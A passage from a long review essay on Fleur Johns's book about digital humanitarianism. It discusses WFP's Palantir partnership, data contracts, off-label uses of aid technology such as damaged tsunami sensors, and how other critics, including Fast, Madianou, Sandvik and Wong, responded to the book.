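Johns's other main example, WFP's partnership with Palantir, is better documented. Palantir is an American data-analytics company founded in 2003. Its early funders included the CIA's investment arm, and its customers include the US military and immigration authorities. WFP announced the $45 million partnership on 5 February 2019, and it drew immediate criticism, as Raymond, Walker McDonald and Chandran (2019) reported. WFP said the partnership would last five years and help it use its data to deliver food and cash.

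The partnership grew out of a pilot that supported Optimus, a tool the World Food Programme (WFP) uses to plan what food to buy and how to deliver it. Staff can compare foods by nutritional value, place of purchase, delivery time and cost. WFP's *Palantir and WFP partner to help transform global humanitarian delivery* reports savings of more than $30 million by early 2019. In Iraq, WFP cut the cost of the food basket, the set of foods each household receives, by more than 10 per cent. It swapped some foods for similar ones or bought them elsewhere, "without reducing nutritional values".

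Johns told Du that a company doing such work tends to turn the question of how to distribute food into questions of nutritional and financial value, "things that you can work out on a ledger". An organisation such as WFP might otherwise see food aid as the start of a relationship with people in need, and want to know how they came to be in need.

The mathematics of choosing foods helps to explain what she means. Planners usually look for the lowest total cost that still provides the minimum energy, protein and other nutrients. Anything they have not entered as a cost or a requirement has no effect on the answer. The calculation might treat lentils and beans as interchangeable, even if the families receiving them have never cooked beans. A change of supplier also shifts income from some farmers or traders to others, and the total cost does not show who gains and who loses.

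But this would be true whoever set up the problem. Optimus was WFP's own tool, so Johns goes too far when she writes of Palantir's "re-configuration" of the food basket. An agency that cannot feed everyone has its own reasons to look for the cheapest adequate basket. WFP was also keen to learn from business, and at the launch its chief intelligence officer held up Netflix and Uber as models, according to Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal*. This fits Johns's broader view that public bodies are becoming more like companies while companies become more like states, but it suggests that WFP adopted business thinking willingly.

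### The partnership in 2026

WFP now runs most of its logistics through a system called DOTS, built on Palantir's Foundry software. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, describes a leaked August 2025 report by WFP's own auditors, who rated the failures in privacy and risk management "high priority" and found no "clearly defined exit strategy". A 2020 legal audit had reportedly flagged contract language that let Palantir use data for "performance improvement". The campaigners fear that Palantir could use the data to train its commercial products.

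According to the letter, WFP renewed the partnership for another five years in July 2026. That date is doubtful, because *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) described WFP as still preparing to renew as of 10 August, and the campaign's own sign-up page, Global Digital Justice Forum's *Endorsement*, places the renewal after the August press coverage of the leaked audit. The renewal could affect more than one agency, because WFP is preparing to lead a UN-wide supply chain reform, as APC's *Drop Palantir* (2026) notes in republishing the letter.

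WFP and its critics also disagree about what data the system handles. Jean-Martin Bauer, a WFP director, told a UN committee that no personal data about the people WFP helps goes through Palantir's software. The campaigners reply that WFP's own reporting lists DOTS among the applications it uses with SCOPE, its database of those people. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* mentions data about aid recipients "in aggregate form", which could be consistent with Bauer's statement. A table of how many households collected rice in each district contains no names, but it might still help an army work out where people have fled and which road their food takes. The campaigners say there is no proof that anyone has misused the data in this way.

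WFP's partnership with Palantir supports Johns's claim about dependence, since an agency without an exit strategy would probably find it hard to leave. It gives less support to her claim about states, because WFP is an international organisation. A government could depend on a contractor in the same way, but this case does not show how often that happens.

### The law behind the screens

Johns argues in her chapter on law and policy that the shift to digital politics depends on a great deal of ordinary legal and administrative work, so it is not inevitable, though people often talk as if it were. Governments that have invested in digital tools may also amend their laws to make use of them, which makes the tools even more important.

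One of her examples is the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which began by regulating telegraphs. It took on telecommunications in general in 1932, has invested in digital technology since 1992, and has reorganised itself around digital humanitarian work. In Wong's account, the ITU is the only UN agency with companies as well as states among its members (p. 180). Companies that sell communications technology can therefore take part in the body that helps set standards for that technology, although only states vote on the ITU's treaties.

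Johns also describes the many multistakeholder agreements in which governments, international organisations, companies and charities commit to shared digital aid projects. These agreements are usually easier to conclude than treaties, partly because no parliament has to approve them, which also means that fewer people examine them.

The most detailed rules are in contracts about data, which in Johns's account create a "miniature-yet-nested legal order" (pp. 192–196). For example, a phone company might let an aid agency use its records after a cyclone, but only keep the data for 90 days and publish only district totals. The order is miniature because it governs a few parties and one set of data, and nested because it depends on national laws, perhaps those of the country where the cyclone struck and of another country whose courts would settle a dispute. If the health ministry asks for village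 totals to plan its clinics, the agency may have to refuse, even if its staff think it should provide them.

Wong points out that Johns was not the first to show how law sustains digital power. Gillian Hadfield, in *Rules for a Flat World* (2016), and Julie Cohen, in *Between Truth and Power* (2019), did so earlier. This makes the chapter less original but no less accurate, and Johns adds material on humanitarian work.

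Wong also complains that contracts come too late in the chapter, which risks "burying the lede". This is the more serious objection, because it bears on Johns's choice to begin from interfaces. Whether Palantir may reuse WFP's data and how WFP could end the arrangement depend on a contract that the public has not seen, and studying every screen in DOTS would not reveal its terms. The people who receive the food are usually not parties to such a contract, so they would have little chance of enforcing it even if they could read it.

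## Use, misuse and the question of reform

People who can't enforce a contract may still be able to use a tool in ways its makers never planned. Johns discusses this possibility in her last chapter, "Uses", which covers how designers want people to use humanitarian tools, how the tools fall out of use, and how people use them for other purposes.

### Wanted and unwanted users

Crowd-sourced tools depend on people who keep watching and reporting, because the data soon goes out of date. Johns calls this use "ritualized and repetitive" in Ravn and Johns. Designers also keep asking for feedback, sometimes because a machine learning system needs more examples and sometimes because they have released a prototype that they expect to improve.

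Users can therefore change a tool by using it, including in ways its designers did not want. Johns calls such use "off-label", a medical term for prescribing a drug for a condition that regulators have not approved it to treat.

To limit off-label use, designers decide in advance who counts as a suitable user and which feedback is worth having. MIND, for example, relies on verified Twitter accounts. Johns argues that such screening excludes many of the people the aid should reach, as well as "bad actors". In her view, the tools combine an "obsession" with drawing these people in and "complete disinterest" in any off-label feedback they want to give. For example, an app might let a flooded family request food, water or shelter, but not report that someone is selling the relief supplies.

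Mirca Madianou, a professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, reached a similar conclusion after years of fieldwork. In *Technocolonialism* (2025), as Fast reports, she argues that agencies collect digital feedback largely to satisfy donors, and that the channels "silence those who have grievances because they are left out" of aid distributions. If an agency questions only the people on its distribution list, it may learn that the rice was late but not that people on the next street got none. Madianou's research makes Johns's claim about screening more credible, since Johns relied more on close study of the tools.

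### The tsunami sensors

Johns's main example of off-label use involves equipment for detecting tsunamis (pp. 213–215). In a common type of warning system, a gauge on the sea floor measures water pressure, and a buoy on the surface relays the readings to shore. In the case Johns describes, local fishermen tied their boats to the equipment and damaged it so badly that it could no longer detect a tsunami. Other people, whom the media called vandals, stole equipment and sold it as scrap metal. As Fast puts it, both groups were directly or indirectly feeding their families.

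Johns infers that a "wider range of persons and activities than typically attract notice" help to shape international order through digital media (p. 27). She adds that digital humanitarianism may be a setting where communities can contest that order's priorities.

The example shows a conflict of priorities. Whoever installed the sensors was preparing for a wave that might not come for decades, while the people living nearby needed an income that week. The example also reverses the pattern in Johns's chapter on emergencies, where digital tools keep people absorbed in the present. Here the equipment was meant to prepare for the future.

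The fishermen are harder to see as contesting international order. A fisherman who needs a place to tie up his boat may have no opinion about disaster agencies' priorities. Even if he meant it as a protest, an official who reads newspaper reports of vandalism will probably send guards. Misuse can change priorities only if somebody recognises it as a claim and responds, perhaps by building a mooring nearby or paying fishermen to look after the buoys.

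Another difficulty is that the warning system stopped working. A tsunami would have endangered everyone on that coast, including families who had gained nothing from the moorings or the scrap. Johns's inference is about who takes part in shaping order, and little follows from it about what the participants owe one another. Fast also raises the loss of warnings, although she allows that the users may have been asserting their humanity and demanding respect.

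Madianou has a better example for Johns's purpose. After Typhoon Haiyan hit the Philippines in 2013, community leaders left some people off the aid lists, and those people sent the leaders a barrage of text messages. They made a clear demand of someone who could act on it and put none of their neighbours at risk.

Governments can also use humanitarian tools for other purposes. In 2017, the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, collected biometric data from Rohingya refugees who had fled from Myanmar to Bangladesh. The refugees protested, partly because they feared that the data would reach the government that had persecuted them, and several years later it did. Johns associates off-label use with "a sense of possibility", but states often have more opportunity for it than refugees do.

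### Why Johns proposes no reforms

Johns wants to show what purposes digital tools serve, who benefits from them, and which "times, spaces, and relations they make and unmake" (p. 224). She does not give verdicts on them. In her chapter on law and policy, she writes that her approach does not offer "arguments for reform" (p. 173). It draws on structuralism, the study of the contrasts that organise a field, such as analogue and digital, and on post-structuralism, the study of where such contrasts break down. Neither provides policy recommendations. Fast takes her remark about reform as a tacit explanation for the whole book's lack of practical proposals.

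Johns told Ravn that the concentration of power and resources she documents is troubling. She also thinks digital technology makes the capacity for violence in humanitarian settings more unequal, because amassing and using data takes a great deal of money. She said she "could have written the book all about that."

She chose instead to keep drawing attention to unresolved tensions in the tools, because she thinks these can give people "footholds for counter-conduct". Counter-conduct is Foucault's word for efforts to be governed differently. For example, a local official who knows that her district's figure on HungerMap LIVE is a model's estimate can dispute it and ask for a survey. In a lecture that same month, *International law is already otherwise*, Johns (2024) argued that people can engage widely, perhaps even democratically, in how international law is changing, despite the hierarchy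 and violence involved.

This explains why Johns did not want to end with a verdict, but it is less clear why she could not also say which footholds people had used successfully. The official in the example has a staff and can probably reach someone at WFP by phone. A hungry family in the official's district has neither advantage, and needs to know whether anyone in its position has ever got a figure changed.

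### Fast's case for benefits and practical advice

Larissa Fast, of the University of Manchester, has worked in humanitarian policy and operations. Her 2026 review essay covers Johns's book, Madianou's *Technocolonialism* and Kristin Bergtora Sandvik's *Humanitarian Extractivism* (2023). She finds all three convincing, but each left her with a sense of "a job undone".

She complains that the authors choose cases that show harm and mostly leave open whether digital technology has done any good. The same troubling cases recur across the books. HungerMap LIVE is in both Johns and Madianou, and WFP's partnership with Palantir and the IrisGuard biometric programme are in all three books. These systems hold a significant share of the data in humanitarian work, but only the largest and richest organisations have access to them. The books also concentrate on very large data sets, whereas many aid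 workers rely on people's stories and spoken or written feedback.

Fast gives two counterexamples from the 2014–2016 Ebola epidemic in West Africa, which she had studied in a 2016 report published by the US Agency for International Development (USAID). In the first, many frontline health workers could not send in their figures because they had no phone credit or stable internet connection. The missing data were read as "no cases", which slowed efforts to contain the disease. In the second, people used a text-messaging platform to pass on rumours about Ebola and the health programmes. Organisations quickly answered the rumours by text and on community radio, and changed their response to the epidemic.

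The example of the missing figures supports both sides. Better connections would have helped, as Fast argues. But the harm happened because someone treated a gap in the data as a fact about the world, a mistake Johns's work should make readers quicker to notice. The rumour platform is stronger evidence for Fast. It shows organisations acting on information that did not fit their plans, so Johns's phrase "complete disinterest" is too sweeping.

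Johns could reply that she uses cases to reopen large questions and never meant them to be representative. That would answer a complaint about statistics, but Fast's complaint is broader. Johns set out to study how legal possibilities "get shut down or opened up", and a tool that helped people would be evidence of possibilities opening up. Readers are also likely to reach an unfavourable verdict when a writer withholds her own but chooses mostly troubling cases.

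Fast also complains that the books offer little to people who have to make decisions. She has sat in policy meetings where people dismissed scholarship as "too academic", and has heard academics criticise aid workers without acknowledging the pressures on them. The Rohingya case is an example of these pressures, since an agency needs a government's permission to work legally in its country and the government may demand data in return. Fast does not excuse what happened, but she wants scholars to help agencies think about what to do in that position.

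In Du and Johns, Johns explains that she does not write for practitioners in this way because she does not see them as the "end users" of scholarship, waiting for ideas from universities. They produce ideas and make rules every day, often in highly problematic ways, so she studies them as theorists. She credits this approach to her teacher David Kennedy, who criticised international lawyers for writing as if their only purpose were to persuade an imagined practitioner to act differently.

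This is respectful, and it avoids the condescension Fast dislikes in other academics. But theorists often give one another advice, and an official deciding whether to hand over refugees' iris scans could be as thoughtful as Johns and still want to know what Johns would do.

### After the closure of USAID

The United States defunded USAID in 2025 and then closed it, and other donors cut their aid budgets too. According to Fast, USAID had paid for much of the data and digital infrastructure that humanitarian work depends on. It is unclear who will now pay to collect data, or whether organisations that are cutting jobs will keep the people who protect it. Fast thinks that giving up digital technology is impossible in practice. She fears that agencies will still hold data about people in crises but protect those people less than they do now. She does not blame the three authors for failing to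 foresee the cuts, since they had all finished their books before January 2025, but she thinks the cuts make the lack of practical options more serious.

If the cuts end funding for household interviews, the model behind HungerMap LIVE, one of the tools in Johns's book, can go on producing estimates, with fewer and fewer recent answers to check them against. The map would look much the same, so the change would be easy to miss. Agencies with less money may also find it harder to refuse a technology company that offers its services cheaply, which would worsen the dependence Johns describes.

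The closure also supports Johns's argument that the shift to digital tools is not inevitable. Much of the data that aid workers relied on turned out to depend on one government's budget.

Fast acknowledges the limits of what she is asking for, writing that many practical solutions "only scratch at the surface of harm". She also agrees with Johns that dashboards such as MIND and HungerMap LIVE rest on the assumption that people who see a crisis will act on it. In Fast's experience, they often don't. She thinks data can help bring about change only alongside political action and broad coalitions.

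### What Madianou and Sandvik blame, and what they propose

Madianou began her research with a year of fieldwork in the Philippines after Typhoon Haiyan. She blames relationships between rich and poor countries that began under colonial rule and that digital technology now strengthens. She writes that colonial officials introduced fingerprinting because they suspected local people of claiming pensions twice, and that UNHCR introduced iris scans to catch refugees who registered twice. Bot Populi contrasts her view that the older structures never went away with theories of "data colonialism", which treat today's extraction of data as a break with historical colonialism.

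She proposes a humanitarianism based on social justice, technology that communities help to design, and political organising in solidarity with people who receive aid. Her example of a successful refusal comes from the war in Ukraine, where civil society groups and the government did not allow agencies to register people biometrically. Fast finds these proposals hopeful but so vast that they remain "somewhat obscure and amorphous". York (2026), in *Mirca Madianou, Technocolonialism*, draws the more definite conclusion that organisations testing biometric or AI tools in camps should read the book as a mandate to stop some of those experiments altogether. She also finds that Madianou's chapter on resistance comes late and is somewhat underdeveloped.

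Sandvik, who trained in law like Johns, blames the habit of extracting data from people while helping them. To receive aid, a person increasingly needs what Sandvik calls a "digital body", a record of things like fingerprints, family links and legal status. An agency can keep this record long after the emergency is over, and the person remains at risk for as long as it exists. Hackers have already broken into the platform that the International Committee of the Red Cross uses to reunite families. PRIO's note on the book describes a sector that experimented on a massive scale and long neglected the risks. Sandvik offers no list of reforms. She presents herself as an insider and critical friend of aid organisations, and Fast infers that her answer is to keep working with them.

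Johns is less inclined to blame a single cause. She told Ravn that she sees a connection between colonialism and technology companies' pursuit of new users, but that the companies also want to get more value from places where they already operate. In Du and Johns, she says she is especially interested in mid-level officials, who get less press coverage than ministers and have to connect governments with the people aid is supposed to help.

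Johns's approach is probably better at showing how many ordinary decisions, most of them well-meant, can add up to a large change. It is less useful for deciding what to stop, because readers have to work out for themselves what follows from her account. By contrast, Madianou gives agencies a reason not to scan people's irises, and Sandvik gives them a reason to collect less data and delete it sooner.

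### Māori data and city commons

In 2026, Johns offered some examples of alternatives when Du asked her for cases that might bring hope. She said that nothing compels states to extract ever more data, and that governments could be competent without gathering it all in one place as a monopoly would.

One of Johns's examples is the work of Māori communities in Aotearoa New Zealand. Māori is a "low-resource language", meaning there is relatively little data for training AI systems in it. Some Māori communities are experimenting with building their own data sets and models, and a network called Te Mana Raraunga works on Māori data sovereignty, broadly the principle that Māori should control data about themselves. As Johns understands it, they want to change the terms on which Māori speakers deal with AI systems that other people dominate. She suggests that speakers of other low-resource languages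 could share resources in a similar way.

Her other example is a set of pilot projects in Amsterdam and Barcelona over the past decade. The two cities have tried to gather residents' data in open repositories, with transparent rules about who governs it, so that its value supports services for them. Johns compares this with climate policy, where cities often went ahead with projects while international negotiations stalled.

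Johns is careful not to generalise too far from such examples. A small Pacific island state has far less power to renegotiate its dealings with large technology companies than the United States, China or India does. Communities within India also have very different relationships to the government's Digital India programme.

These examples answer part of Fast's criticism. They are constructive, and they concern who controls data and who benefits from it, which matters a great deal to people receiving aid. But neither is a humanitarian project. Barcelona's residents can vote out their city government, and Māori communities have their own institutions, while a family that has just crossed a border usually can't vote there and may have to register to get food. Johns also doesn't say what the city pilots achieved or who would pay for a similar repository in a refugee camp.

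Fast gives an example from Ukraine that is closer to what she is asking for. Aid recipients there have asked organisations to delete their data under the "right to be forgotten". An agency can act on such a request without first transforming the whole humanitarian system. But the right depends on the law behind it, and some aid organisations have legal immunities that would make it hard to enforce.

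### Other reviews

Wendy Wong, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia, admires the book despite her objections to its central concept, its account of sensopolitics and its chapters on states and law. She calls it "a master class in theoretical synthesis and granular case work" and prescient about how digital technology has changed humanitarian work.

Wong's overall complaint is that Johns "pulls [her] punches" by staying within humanitarianism. She finds the book "strangely mute" about neighbouring fields that digital technology has also changed, such as human rights, labour unions and immigration. Johns widens her view when she discusses use and misuse, drawing on the media theorist Wendy Hui Kyong Chun, but Wong thinks this comes too late. Tools in every field end up serving purposes their designers did not intend, so Johns could have used this point to justify the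 book's large theoretical framework from the beginning.

The complaint about timing seems right. The last chapter is also the shortest, at about 20 pages, going by the table of contents on obalkyknih.cz. The complaint about scope is more a matter of taste. Wong's own *We, the Data* (2023) is about human rights in the digital age, so she naturally sees what Johns could have added. But much of what Wong praises is detailed work on particular cases, and a book that also covered unions and immigration would have had less room for it.

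The *London Review of International Law* published responses to the book by Stephen Humphreys, Claudia Aradau and Margie Cheesman. The bookseller Book Curl quotes from all three alongside promotional endorsements by Martti Koskenniemi, Marion Fourcade, Kate Crawford and Didier Fassin. Because Book Curl's extracts are there to sell the book, they are a poor guide to the reviewers' criticisms.

Humphreys calls the book "thoroughly enjoyable" and offers the analogy of "global digital bindweed". Bindweed climbs by winding itself around other plants and is very hard to pull out. The analogy suits Johns's account of digital tools that grow around older institutions without replacing them, although Johns is more tolerant of tools such as dashboards than the comparison suggests. Cheesman thinks other researchers can adapt Johns's theory to study how people create freedom and safety together, against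 detention, policing and the technologies that support them.

Aradau disagrees most directly with Fast. She considers it "a crucial contribution" that Johns keeps questions about the future of digital humanitarianism open, and she points to the "prospects for doing otherwise" throughout the book. That openness may well be more valuable to a researcher than to an aid worker who has to choose a database this year.

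Johns has ties to both law journals. Her biography at the European University Institute lists her as an advisory editor of the *London Review of International Law* and a member of the editorial board of the *American Journal of International Law*, which published Wong's review. The review is critical enough to suggest that these ties did not protect her. Still, Fast's essay, which appeared in a journal of ethics and international affairs, gives more weight to what aid workers need from such a book.
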